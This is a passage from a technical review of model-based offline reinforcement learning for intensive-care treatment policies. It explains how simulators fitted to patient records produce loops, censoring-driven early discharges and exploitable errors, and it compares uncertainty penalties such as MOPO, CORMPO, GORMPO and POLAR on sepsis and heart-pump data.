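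To test their policies, Böck and colleagues built one simulator from 80 per cent of the patients and another from the remaining 20 per cent. The two simulators often predicted different effects for the same treatment. Böck and colleagues attribute the loops to these differences. The loops arose when a policy that always chose the treatment that looked best was close to optimal in the training simulator. They also found that the number of states mattered, and saw this as a sign of overfitting.

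A loop can arise by chance when data are scarce. Suppose every recorded patient given one treatment in state A moved to state B, and every patient given another in state B moved back to A. If the policy chooses those two treatments, simulated patients can never leave the loop. Short time steps make this more likely. If stays average 58 hours, the chance of a stay ending in any one hour is about 1.7 per cent, so there is a 70 per cent chance that 20 hourly observations include no ending. With four-hour steps, that chance is about 24 per cent.

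The reward can also favour loops. Böck and colleagues gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, so a policy earns zero for a patient who never leaves. That is more than the expected reward for any ending where the chance of survival is below 50 per cent. They don't say whether their policy exploited this.

To solve this, they randomised the policy so that it chose the top-ranked treatment half of the time, the second-ranked a quarter of the time, and so on. The loops disappeared because a patient would eventually receive a treatment that led out. This made it possible to score the policy, but it didn't correct the transition estimates, and half of the choices were no longer the top-ranked treatment.

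Under the learned policy, 99.8 per cent of patients survived for 90 days in the training simulator. In the test simulator, 88.8 per cent did, compared with 85.4 per cent under the clinicians' policy. When the researchers used 28-day survival instead, the learned policy did worse than the clinicians' in the test simulator, at 87.1 per cent compared with 89.6. The fall of 11 percentage points or more between the two simulators is strong evidence of overfitting in the strict sense, so chance probably contributed more to the loops than to Ji and colleagues' early endings.

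### Counting only real endings

The remedy for censoring is to count a discharge only when a patient actually left. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 4 per cent chance of leaving at every step, and the records stop after 20 steps. About 558 patients will have left by then, and 442 will still be there. All 1,000 patients together contribute 13,950 recorded steps, or about 14 each, which is close to the average in the AI Clinician's data.

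If researchers treat all 1,000 records as finished stays, they estimate the chance of leaving at 1,000/13,950, or 7.2 per cent. Counting only the 558 real endings gives the correct estimate, 558/13,950, or 4 per cent. With the wrong estimate, 36 per cent of simulated patients leave on the first day, compared with 22 per cent with the correct one.

A recent simulator of intensive care builds this correction into its training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to help hospitals plan beds and staff. It treats death and live discharge as competing events, each with its own rate. For time interval $k$, of length $\Delta t_k$, the probability that neither has happened yet is

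$$S_k=S_{k-1}\,e^{-(\lambda_{D,k}+\lambda_{L,k})\Delta t_k}$$

where $\lambda_{D,k}$ is the rate of death and $\lambda_{L,k}$ the rate of live discharge. The probability that death comes first, and in that interval, is

$$p_{D,k}=(S_{k-1}-S_k)\,\frac{\lambda_{D,k}}{\lambda_{D,k}+\lambda_{L,k}}$$

During training, a patient who died counts towards $p_D$, and one who went home counts towards the matching probability for discharge. A patient whose record stopped before either event counts towards $S$, the probability that neither death nor discharge has happened yet, so the network isn't trained to treat the end of a record as a discharge.

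Li and colleagues simulated 670 patients from outside the training data, 16 times each, for up to 14 days. The average stay was 2.92 days, compared with 2.80 in the records, and the median was 1.92 days, compared with 1.74. By day 14, 92.1 per cent of simulated patients had left alive, compared with 89.9 per cent of real ones. Too few simulated patients died, 5.3 per cent compared with 7.6 per cent in the records. Li and colleagues had also adjusted the event rates using data from a separate group of patients, so the training method may not be the only reason the results were close to the records.

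The simulated stays had accurate lengths, but the discharges still weren't realistic in every respect. In the simulation, 40 per cent of episodes of breathing support had no recorded stop before the patient left intensive care or reached day 14, compared with 10.6 per cent in the records. Ji and colleagues' simulator similarly discharged patients who were still on vasopressors. Li and colleagues haven't yet used their model to learn treatment policies, so no policy has been trained that could exploit the way it ends stays.

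### Adding elapsed time

Some time limits are part of the task, and others only mark where the data stop. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends treating the two differently. If the limit is part of the task, the policy's input needs to include the time remaining. Otherwise, endings at the limit appear to be random events that could happen in any state, and their apparent probability depends on the policy's behavior. For example, if a program spends a whole episode of $T$ steps in one state, it will estimate the chance of an ending there as $1/T$ per step.

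If the limit only marks where the data stop, the program shouldn't treat it as an ending. Pardo and colleagues set the learning target to

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at a real ending}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the state in which the data stopped. They tested this on a simulated one-legged robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million.

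An intensive-care stay belongs with the second kind, because it continues after the record stops. But unlike the robot's trainers, sepsis researchers know the patient's outcome after 90 days, and replacing it with an estimate would discard information. They could instead add a separate final state for patients who were still in intensive care when the record stopped, with a reward based on the 90-day outcome. The policy would then learn from that outcome without the simulator treating the end of the record as a discharge. The simulator would still need the step number, or it would send patients to this new state too early.

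Adding the step number to a counting simulator requires much more data. With 750 states, 20 steps and 25 treatments, there are 375,000 combinations, but Ji and colleagues' data contain roughly 267,000 recorded steps, an average of less than one per combination. Adding the step number would therefore correct a specification error but cause severe overfitting.

A simpler option is to let only the chance of leaving depend on time, or to divide time into a few broad periods. Li and colleagues took the second approach in two simple counting models that they built for comparison, with five states and four periods since admission. One also used the time a patient had spent in the current state. To keep its estimates stable, they added 50 imaginary observations to each group, drawn from the simpler model's predictions. On 256 stays, the average error in the share of patients in each state was 1.24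 per cent for the more detailed model, 1.53 for the simpler one and 1.58 for the neural network. A small model that includes time can evidently reproduce how long patients stay as well as a large one can, but it would be much too crude to choose doses.

### Fixed horizons

Researchers can also predict the outcome over a fixed period instead of using a termination model. The SepsisAgent simulator in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* has a component that estimates a patient's clinical outcome over a fixed number of future steps. If every patient's simulation covers the same length of time, a policy can't receive its reward sooner by ending the stay.

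The choice of period affects what the policy learns. Pardo and colleagues saw this in the hopping robot. When its policy was given the time limit and rewarded for distance, the robot threw itself forward at the last moment, because falling after the limit did not reduce its reward. A sepsis policy with a short horizon could likewise raise blood pressure now in a way that causes organ damage next week.

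The definition of survival can cause the same problem. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a 72-hour window and counts a patient as dead only if death came within 48 hours of the last observation. Mortality in its data is 9.2 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent within 90 days in the AI Clinician's data. The two studies selected their patients differently, but later deaths probably account for much of the gap. A patient who dies a week after the window closes counts as a survivor, and the policy gets the full reward.

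### Shorter time steps

Four-hour steps blur the end of a stay, so shorter ones might help. Sun and Tang tested whether shorter steps lead to better policies, using the same 18,377 stays at four step sizes, from one hour to eight. They trained policies on the records, without a simulator, and then scored each policy on test data prepared at all four sizes. To do this, they repeated a long-step treatment over several short steps, or combined short-step treatments into a long one.

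The table gives their results for policies trained with a fixed estimate of what clinicians would do, based on similar patients. Survival earned 100 points and death earned none. The clinicians scored 94.1. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients who contribute to the estimate of a policy's score.

| Policy's time step | Value on one-hour data | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
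|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best overall and were the most stable. The evidence for improved survival is weak. On four-hour data, the four policies are within about half a point of one another, and each estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval about four points wide. On one-hour data, the four-hour policy has the highest value, but that estimate is based on the equivalent of 26 patients. When a neural network estimated the clinicians' choices instead, the results were less stable and shorter steps no longer had a consistent advantage.

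The study can't show whether shorter steps prevent early discharge, because it included no simulated stays. It also kept the reward for patients who were alive when their record stopped, so a simulator built from the same data would need the same correction for censoring.

Shorter steps can make early endings more common. A 52-hour stay takes 13 predictions with four-hour steps and 52 with one-hour steps. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of a false ending, about 12 per cent of such stays would be cut short with four-hour steps and 40 per cent with one-hour steps. Shorter steps also reduce the value of later rewards unless the discount factor is raised. At 0.99 per step, the reward of 10.5 from the earlier example is worth 9.2 after 52 hours with four-hour steps, but only 6.2 with one-hour steps. To keep the same preference for speed, researchers would have to raise the hourly discount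 factor to about 0.9975. Sun and Tang trained with 0.99 at every step size, so training with shorter steps also favoured early rewards more strongly.

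## Keeping the policy within the recorded data

Over a simulated stay of 13 four-hour steps, errors in the early predictions carry into the later ones. Suppose two simulators each add an error of 2 mmHg to a patient's predicted blood pressure at every step. In the first, nine tenths of any existing error carries over to the next step, so the total error after 13 steps is about 15 mmHg. In the second, existing errors grow by a tenth at each step, so the total is about 49 mmHg. Both simulators would score the same on a test of one-step accuracy.

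The policy adds to the problem by choosing treatments that clinicians would not have, which leads simulated patients into states that clinicians' actions never produced. Doctors who see a patient's blood pressure falling usually increase support, so the records contain few patients with low pressure and little treatment. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, found that very few patients in their heart pump records were unstable while the pump was at a low setting. A simulator fitted to such records is least reliable for the patients who would be harmed most by losing support.

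### How wrong the estimated value can be

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true expected return of policy $\pi$ and $\hat\eta(\pi)$ its expected return in the simulator. Replacing the simulator with reality one step at a time, and adding up the changes, gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\bigl[g(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the error from a single prediction. It equals the average true value of the next states the simulator predicts, minus the average true value of the next states that would really follow. The expectation is over the states and treatments the policy reaches in the simulator.

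If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, no state can be worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total difference between the simulator's next-state probabilities and the true ones. Then

$$\bigl|\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)\bigr|\le\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The square appears because an error can occur at every step and each error can affect all later rewards. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound from $90\,r_{\max}\epsilon$ to $9{,}900\,r_{\max}\epsilon$, while the highest possible return grows only tenfold. To guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the highest return, $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.011 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.001 at $\gamma=0.99$. Planning less far ahead therefore tightens the bound as well as limiting overfitting.

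For example, suppose the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting. If the simulator puts 2 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states at each step, its estimate of survival after 13 steps can be wrong by up to 26 percentage points. That is the worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But policy training favours errors that raise the predicted return, so researchers can't count on this.

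Testing a simulator on new patients doesn't measure the $\epsilon$ in this bound, which also covers treatments that clinicians rarely choose.

### The same data with and without fresh experience

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a program performs when it can't test its policy. They used DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a policy inside a learned simulator, on 31 tasks in robot movement, object handling and simple video games. One program, the "active" agent, collected its own data for a million steps. A "passive" agent received all of that data from the start but collected none. A third, the "tandem" agent, received the same batches of data in the same order as the active agent and differed only in its random starting weights.

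The two offline agents did worse than the active agent on many of the tasks, especially the tandem agent. In a maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. The offline agents had gone to places where the simulator had less data to learn from.

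All three agents had the same million steps of data, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the loss of self-correction. When the active agent's policy exploits an error in the simulator, the agent goes where it expects a high reward, fails to get it, and adds that failure to its data. An offline agent can't collect this corrective data. Giving the offline agents the active agent's simulator reduced the gap in some tasks but left a large one in others, so drift in the policy itself also mattered.

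An offline agent trained only on the later, more skilful half of the active agent's data did worse than one trained on all of it, because skilled behaviour covers fewer situations. Data from deliberate exploration helped, but on the hardest tasks a mix of exploring and pursuing the goal worked better than exploring alone. Hospital records resemble the skilled half of the data. Doctors don't try different treatments just to make a dataset more varied, so the closest substitute for exploration is the differences between doctors' habits.

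Letting the passive agent collect some data with its own policy largely solved the problem. When the agent collected data only after its simulator was given unfamiliar situations, the new data made up an average of 5.67 per cent of the total across the 31 tasks. A hospital can't try out an untested sepsis policy even on that scale, so researchers have looked for ways to restrain the policy during training.

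### Short rollouts from recorded patients

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, limits how far a rollout can drift. It works as follows:

1. The program fits several neural networks to the data, each with different random starting weights. Each network predicts an average and a spread for the next state and the reward. Together they are called an ensemble.
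2. It picks recorded states at random and runs the current policy from each for a few simulated steps.
3. It mixes the simulated steps with recorded ones and uses them to update the policy and its value estimates.
4. It returns to step 2 with the updated policy.

In their heart-pump study, Tumay and colleagues used seven networks and five-step rollouts, and took 5 per cent of the training data from the records. After five steps, the blood-pressure error in the earlier example would have grown to about 12 mmHg instead of 49 mmHg.

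Even with a short rollout, the program has to look further ahead by estimating what the state after the fifth step is worth, and that state may be one that no real patient was ever in. If the estimate is too high, training will also overvalue the treatments that led to that state. Janner and colleagues designed MBPO for programs that keep collecting real data, which would correct such an estimate, but a fixed set of hospital records provides no new data to correct it.

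### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The equation for the value error suggests a remedy. If the program subtracted $\gamma\,|g(s,a)|$ from the reward at every step, a policy's score in the simulator could never exceed its true return. Nobody can calculate $g$, because it depends on the true probabilities. Model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a substitute to MBPO:

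$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the simulator's uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The guarantee holds only if $\lambda u$ is at least as large as $\gamma|g|$ wherever the policy goes.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compares several choices of $u$. MOPO uses the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts. MOReL, another method from 2020, uses the largest disagreement between any two networks' average predictions. The original MOReL also changes the simulator so that when the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the simulated patient moves to an extra state with a low value and stays there.

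In a sepsis simulator, that extra state would have to be worth less than death. Suppose instead that survival scores 15, death −15 and the extra state −5. A patient with a 30 per cent chance of survival has an expected reward of −6, so the policy would do better by giving her a treatment nobody has tried, which leads to the extra state.

MOBILE, a method from 2023, penalises disagreement about value instead. The program calculates what each network's predicted next state would be worth and lowers its value estimate when these values differ. If the networks disagree about a patient's heart rate but the difference does not affect her expected outcome, the penalty is almost zero.

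The choice of $u$ can decide the treatment, as an invented example shows. Hundreds of patients in a certain state received the usual treatment, and their responses varied. A handful received the rare treatment, and all happened to respond alike. The penalty is 0.1 points per mmHg.

| | Usual treatment | Rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Five networks' predictions of blood pressure (mmHg) | 66, 67, 67, 67, 68 | 60, 66, 69, 72, 75 |
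| Largest spread any network predicts | 9 | 6 |
| Largest disagreement between networks | 2 | 15 |
| Reward minus penalty on spread | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Reward minus penalty on disagreement | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 |

With a penalty on the predicted spread, the policy picks the rare treatment, and with a penalty on disagreement it picks the usual one.

### Why ordinary variation can attract a penalty

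The spread a network predicts comes largely from real differences between patients, called aleatoric uncertainty. More records would allow more precise estimates of these differences but wouldn't make them smaller. A policy needs protection only from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few records and shrinks as the data grow.

In intensive care, two patients with identical measurements can respond very differently to the same treatment, partly because the records leave out some of the causes. Tumay and colleagues point out that patients on heart pumps also have surgery and drugs that their simulator doesn't include. The simulator will therefore predict a wide spread of responses to a pump setting even with thousands of examples, and a penalty on that spread discourages settings that doctors use safely every day.

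Disagreement between networks is a better but imperfect guide to missing data, because networks trained on the same records can agree on a prediction far outside them. Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties can assign high certainty to data unlike anything in training. They also tested how well the penalties identify errors that a policy exploits. They trained policies in a simulator without any penalty, picked those whose predicted return was most inflated, and repeated the same steps in the true environment. In at least some tasks, the penalties identified these errors, which they are meant to catch, less well than errors on data that other policies had collected. For a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between MOPO's penalty and the true error was 0.58 for the exploiting policies and 0.78 for the other data. For MOReL's measure, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.79.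 For a hopping robot, the correlations were no lower for the exploiting policies.

The same experiments led Lu and colleagues to question MBPO's use of short rollouts. Longer rollouts with a larger penalty usually gave better policies in their robot tasks. Short rollouts may matter mainly when nothing else restrains the policy.

A penalty at every step could also shorten stays in a hospital simulator. In an earlier example, a patient's survival reward was worth 10.5 points if she left now and 9.2 points if she left 13 steps later. With a penalty of 0.5 at each of those steps, the longer stay would be worth only about 3.1. This would create a much stronger incentive to pick treatments that end the stay, unless the ending itself was uncertain enough to be penalized. None of the tests described here measured this effect.

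### Penalising unfamiliar combinations

Researchers can also leave the simulator's predictions out of the penalty and measure how common a combination of state and treatment is in the records. Tumay and colleagues' method, CORMPO, uses

$$u(s,a)=\tau-\log p(s,a)$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the estimated density of similar records and $\tau$ is a threshold. The program estimates the density from the 100 nearest recorded examples. Combinations less common than the threshold lose points, and more common ones gain them.

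In the rebuilt AI Clinician, clinicians gave the usual treatment to 161 of the 632 patients in the surgical patient's state and the recommended one to 6. With these shares in place of $p$ and a threshold of 5 per cent, $u$ is −1.63 for the usual treatment and 1.66 for the recommended one. If the predicted rewards are again 1.0 and 1.6, setting $\lambda=0.5$ changes them to 1.81 and 0.77, and the policy picks the usual treatment. The six patients' good luck and the variation among the other 161 no longer determine the choice.

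The bonus for common combinations pulls the policy towards whatever doctors did most often, even where the records contain plenty of evidence for something better. It could also affect length of stay, since the policy earns a bonus for every step a simulated patient spends in a familiar state.

### Weaning patients from heart pumps

Tumay and colleagues tested CORMPO on patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood to the organs. Historically, 50 to 80 per cent of patients with this condition died. A small pump in the heart supports the circulation, and doctors lower its setting in steps as the patient recovers. The study covered 379 patients with an average of 65.5 hours of records each, which gave 13,399 training samples. The policy chose one of eight pump settings every hour for six hours.

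The main reward measured whether blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility (how strongly the pressure rises and falls with each beat) stayed in a safe range. Two other measures recorded jumps of more than two pump levels and whether the policy lowered the level when the patient was stable. Tumay and colleagues trained each method five times and scored all the policies in a separate simulator fitted to the same patients.

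| | Physiological reward (higher is better) | Large jumps (lower is better) | Weaning score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

Both MBPO and MOPO did worse than the clinicians on the physiological reward. MOPO scored 0.047 lower than MBPO, which Tumay and colleagues take as a sign that its penalty punishes noise. But each method's results had a standard deviation of about 0.13 between training runs, so these results alone don't show that the penalty did harm.

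In a more informative experiment, the team generated 5,000 artificial patient courses in their simulator and made a second version with random noise added to 80 per cent of the transitions. The noise lowered MBPO's reward by 4 per cent, MOPO's by 10.6 per cent and CORMPO's by less than 0.1 per cent. One would expect this pattern if a penalty on spread penalises noise as if it were danger. However, CORMPO had different settings for the two datasets, so retuning may explain part of its stability.

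CORMPO's training for the real patients also included a direct penalty for large jumps, which helps to explain its very low score on that measure. The noisy experiment is better evidence for the density penalty itself, because the team set the jump penalty to zero and CORMPO still scored 1.223, compared with 1.064 for MBPO.

The method is sensitive to how it estimates density. When Tumay and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour estimate with a neural network called RealNVP, the physiological reward fell from 0.687 to 0.516, below the clinicians' score. They had also tuned the method in the same simulator that produced the final scores, which favours it.

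CORMPO has a mathematical guarantee that its true return can't fall far below its penalised return. The guarantee applies if the simulator's error grows no faster than a constant $C$ times $u$ and $\lambda$ is set to $\gamma\,r_{\max}C/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards limited to 2 points and $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda$ equals $198C$. The team used $\lambda=0.005$ for the real patients, so the guarantee applies only if $C$ is about 0.000025 or less. Nobody has measured $C$, so only the experiments support this setting.

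### Better density estimates and uncertain endings

A follow-up study by Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, introduced GORMPO, which estimates density with one of several types of generative neural network. It drops the bonus for common combinations and limits the penalty:

$$u=\tanh\bigl(\max(\tau-\log p,\,0)\bigr)$$

The value of $u$ can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed $\lambda$, however unfamiliar the combination is. This cap makes training more stable but can leave the penalty too weak. In the surgical patient's case, $u$ would be 0 for the usual treatment and 0.93 for the rare one. With $\lambda=0.5$, the rare treatment's reward after the penalty would be about 1.14, still higher than the usual treatment's 1.0. The usual treatment would score higher only if $\lambda$ were above about 0.65.

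No method was best on all three measures for the same heart-pump patients. A method that uses a strict constraint to keep the policy near the data had the best physiological reward, but it changed the pump setting more often and did little to wean patients. CORMPO had the fewest large jumps but weaned patients poorly. The RealNVP version of GORMPO had the highest average weaning score. Two other versions never applied a penalty during training because their networks classified every simulated step as close to the recorded data. Researchers who use such a penalty need to check that it takes effect.

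GORMPO measures how common the treatment and the next state are together, but ignores the current state. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't distinguish between earlier states that lead to the same result. This would be a serious gap for sepsis. If a simulator moved a patient from severe shock to normal blood pressure in one step without any drug, the impossible recovery would carry no penalty, because normal blood pressure without treatment would be very common in the records.

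The 2026 study also tested three simulated robots on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The team removed 22 to 27.5 per cent of the data from one region to reduce coverage.

| | MBPO | MBPO with the best density penalty | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 63.7 | 89.9 | 104.0 |
| Hopper | 4.8 | 14.1 | 95.2 |
| Walker | 3.2 | 10.1 | 116.0 |

Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, but hopper and walker episodes vary in length, and plain MBPO's performance collapsed on those two tasks. Tumay and colleagues attribute this to small prediction errors, which quickly take the simulated robot into unfamiliar states, and to MBPO's sensitivity to mistakes about when an episode ends. A density penalty helped a great deal with the half-cheetah but hardly at all with the other two.

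This matters for sepsis because hospital stays, like the hopper's episodes, end at different times. The heart-pump task always lasts six hours, so it is closer to the half-cheetah, and a good result there is weak evidence that a density penalty would prevent early discharge. MOBILE's penalty on disagreement among value estimates looks more promising, but the robots also differ in how easily they fall over, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of episodes ending at different times.

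Combining the two penalties gave mixed results. Three of the five density estimates raised MOBILE's hopper score from 95.2 to about 113, but one of those three lowered its walker score from 116.0 to 49.2. The estimator that was best at recognising unfamiliar data usually produced the best policy, but for the hopper, the best density penalty for MBPO came from a network that poorly distinguished familiar from unfamiliar data and penalised nearly everything.

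The team chose $\lambda$ for the robots by trying candidate policies in the true environment for 100 episodes. Hospitals have no equivalent way to test policies. For the heart pumps, the team chose $\lambda$ using the same simulator that scored the policies.

### Penalties with a statistical guarantee

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, start from a statistical bound on the simulator's error. Their penalty $\Gamma(h,a)$ is a number large enough that, with high probability, the true next-state probabilities differ from the estimated ones by no more than $\Gamma$ in total. The symbol $h$ stands for the patient's complete history, so the method doesn't assume that the current measurements contain everything relevant. The penalised reward is

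$$\tilde r(h,a)=\hat r(h,a)-c\,\Gamma(h,a)$$

In the simplest case, where each combination of state and treatment has its own estimate, $\Gamma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ observations. The surgical patient's rare treatment has 6 observations and the usual one has 161, so the rare treatment's penalty would be about five times as large.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The bound has to hold for every history and treatment. The records have to cover what the best policy would do, though they don't need to cover every possible treatment. All patients must also face their decisions at matching times, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues say is often untrue in practice.

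Even under these assumptions, long stays require a great deal of data. With $K$ decisions per patient, the number of patients required for a given accuracy grows roughly as $K^4$ when the transitions follow a linear model. Going from 3 decisions to 13 would require about 350 times as many patients.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation study gives unusually direct evidence of overfitting. They invented a disease with two measurements, two treatments and three decisions, and fitted a simulator to the simulated patient records. With 200 patients whose doctors chose the best treatment 75 per cent of the time, the policy trained without a penalty did worse than one trained with a moderate penalty, "likely due to overfitting". Confounding by hidden factors, censoring and a badly specified model can't explain this result, because the study had none of them.

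The penalty helped more when treatment varied less. A penalty helped at every sample size when doctors chose the best treatment 95 per cent of the time. When they chose it 55 per cent of the time, a small penalty or none worked best, and a large one did harm. With enough patients, the strength of the penalty stopped mattering, as one would expect if the problem was chance error in the estimates.

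They then applied POLAR to 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using only the first three decisions of each stay and rewarding lower organ-failure scores. Of the five penalty strengths they tried, including zero, the second strongest gave the highest estimated value and the strongest did worse. This agrees with the simulation, but with only three decisions, a policy could not discharge anyone early or accumulate errors over a long rollout.

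### Averaging over possible simulators

SOReL, a Bayesian method published in 2025, keeps many possible simulators and weights each by how well it fits the records, which gives a posterior distribution over simulators. If a policy does well in some plausible simulators and badly in others, the records aren't enough to tell how good it is. SOReL uses this variation to estimate the policy's real performance and choose the training settings without a trial in the real environment.

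The surgical patient's counts show how a posterior measures the uncertainty in a survival rate. All six patients given the rare treatment survived, and a single fitted simulator would give only that 100 per cent survival rate. If every survival rate is equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 65 and 99 per cent. With 148 survivors out of 161, the range is about 88 to 95 per cent.

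This approach assumes that one of the candidate simulators is close to the truth and that the starting probabilities are reasonable. If all the simulators leave out how ill the patients were, more records will narrow the posterior around a wrong answer.

### Mixing real and imagined patient courses

In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) try to keep the policy close to the patient records by choosing what it trains on. They describe no penalty for uncertainty. Their simulator compresses each patient's measurements into a hidden state, accounting for which measurements are missing and for how long. Training then has two phases.

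In the first phase, the program takes 50 steps from a real patient's record and adds 10 simulated steps. For the real steps, training makes the clinicians' choice more likely when the return was better than expected and less likely when it was worse. In the second phase, the policy trains only on simulated courses of 15 steps, each starting from a state in the records.

The first phase is supposed to keep the policy realistic before the second lets it explore. Xu and colleagues tested this on 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, using two estimates of policy value that rely on patients whose doctors made similar choices:

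| Training | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps plus 10 simulated steps only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Fully simulated courses only | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Both phases | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Leaving out the first phase made no difference to either estimate. Xu and colleagues call the result surprising and take it as a sign that their simulator produces useful patient courses. The result also doesn't support the idea that starting with real records improves the final policy. The first phase might still have made the policy safer in ways these estimates don't measure.

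The number of simulated steps in the first phase had a modest effect. Five or ten steps gave nearly identical results, while thirty or fifty gave lower ones, perhaps because the simulator drifts over longer rollouts. Xu and colleagues also estimate that 14.25 per cent of sepsis patients would die under their policy, but this is below their own 95 per cent confidence interval of 14.6 to 17.5 per cent.

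Without a penalty, the method relies on the simulator staying accurate for 15 steps under treatments the policy chooses. The second phase is also the last, so no later phase brings the policy back towards the records.

### Errors that the records support

A penalty for poor coverage does not correct an error that appears in many of the records. In the earlier invented example of confounding, a helpful drug looked deadly, and 720 of the 1,000 patients went untreated. Because giving no drug is more common in those records, CORMPO's formula would favour it by a further $\lambda\log(720/280)$, or about $0.94\lambda$ points, and so strengthen the wrong conclusion.

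Disagreement between the networks in the ensemble would not reveal the error either, because they all learn from the same records and make the same mistake.

Censoring causes the same difficulty. The rebuilt AI Clinician's data contain 1,714 artificial endings at the time limit among 90-day survivors alone, enough for an ensemble to predict confidently that patients in the same condition leave at once. A penalty might discourage a rare treatment whose few recipients happened to go home early, but it would not remove these artificial endings.

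Researchers could investigate why a policy is unrealistic by gradually strengthening a density penalty and watching which behaviours change. If a mild penalty stops the policy from recommending rare doses but not from discharging patients within hours, poor coverage probably explains the doses, and the discharges probably have another cause. The test works only with mild penalties, because a strong enough penalty makes any policy imitate the doctors, and its recommendations will then look sensible even if the simulator is badly confounded.

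## Checking the simulator against real patient records

Researchers can look for most of these faults by comparing the simulator's predictions with the records of patients left out of its training. A team can run the first four tests below before training a new policy. The refitting and counting tests check the policy as well.

### Replaying the clinicians' treatment

Researchers start the simulator from the first recorded state of each held-out patient and use a model of the clinicians' choices to select each treatment. They run many rollouts per patient and compare the spread of stay lengths, outcomes and vital signs with the records. Because this check doesn't use a trained policy, a mismatch points to an error in the simulator or in the model of the clinicians.

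Replaying each patient's exact doses, as Kiani and colleagues did, avoids modelling the clinicians, but the doses stop making sense once the simulated patient's condition differs from the real one's. To summarise the results, they proposed the normalised trajectory mean. For measurement $j$ it is

$$m_j=\frac{\bar x_j}{\sum x_{j,\text{real}}^2}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the average over all rollouts, with zeros for any missing steps, and the denominator adds up the squares of the recorded values.

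This average can miss the fault that Kiani and colleagues' simulator had. On a normalised scale, zero usually stands for the average patient. If a simulator discharged everyone after one step, zeros would fill nearly all of each stay and every mean would be close to zero, as would the means in the real records. An oxygen level that swings evenly between +2 and −2 also has the same mean as one that stays at zero. Kiani and colleagues offered the measure as a sanity check and acknowledged that it captures little of the variation.

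Even a good match on length of stay can hide errors in what happens during the stay. The intensive-care simulator built by Li and colleagues closely matched the recorded average stay, but its patients received organ support in the wrong pattern:

| | Simulated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Started breathing support within 14 days | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Started circulatory support within 14 days | 42.7% | 27.3% |
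| Share of patient-hours on both | 0.63% | 1.16% |
| Average breathing support that ended with a recorded stop | 20.6 hours | 38.7 hours |

The number of times a simulated patient started circulatory support also varied too little, with about 27 per cent of the variance seen in real patients. This simulator predicts treatments as part of the patient's course, so some of these errors may come from how it models doctors' decisions.

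Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patient courses at once. Its square is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are real courses, $y$ and $y'$ are simulated ones, and $k$ is large for similar courses and near zero for very different ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, the result is zero.

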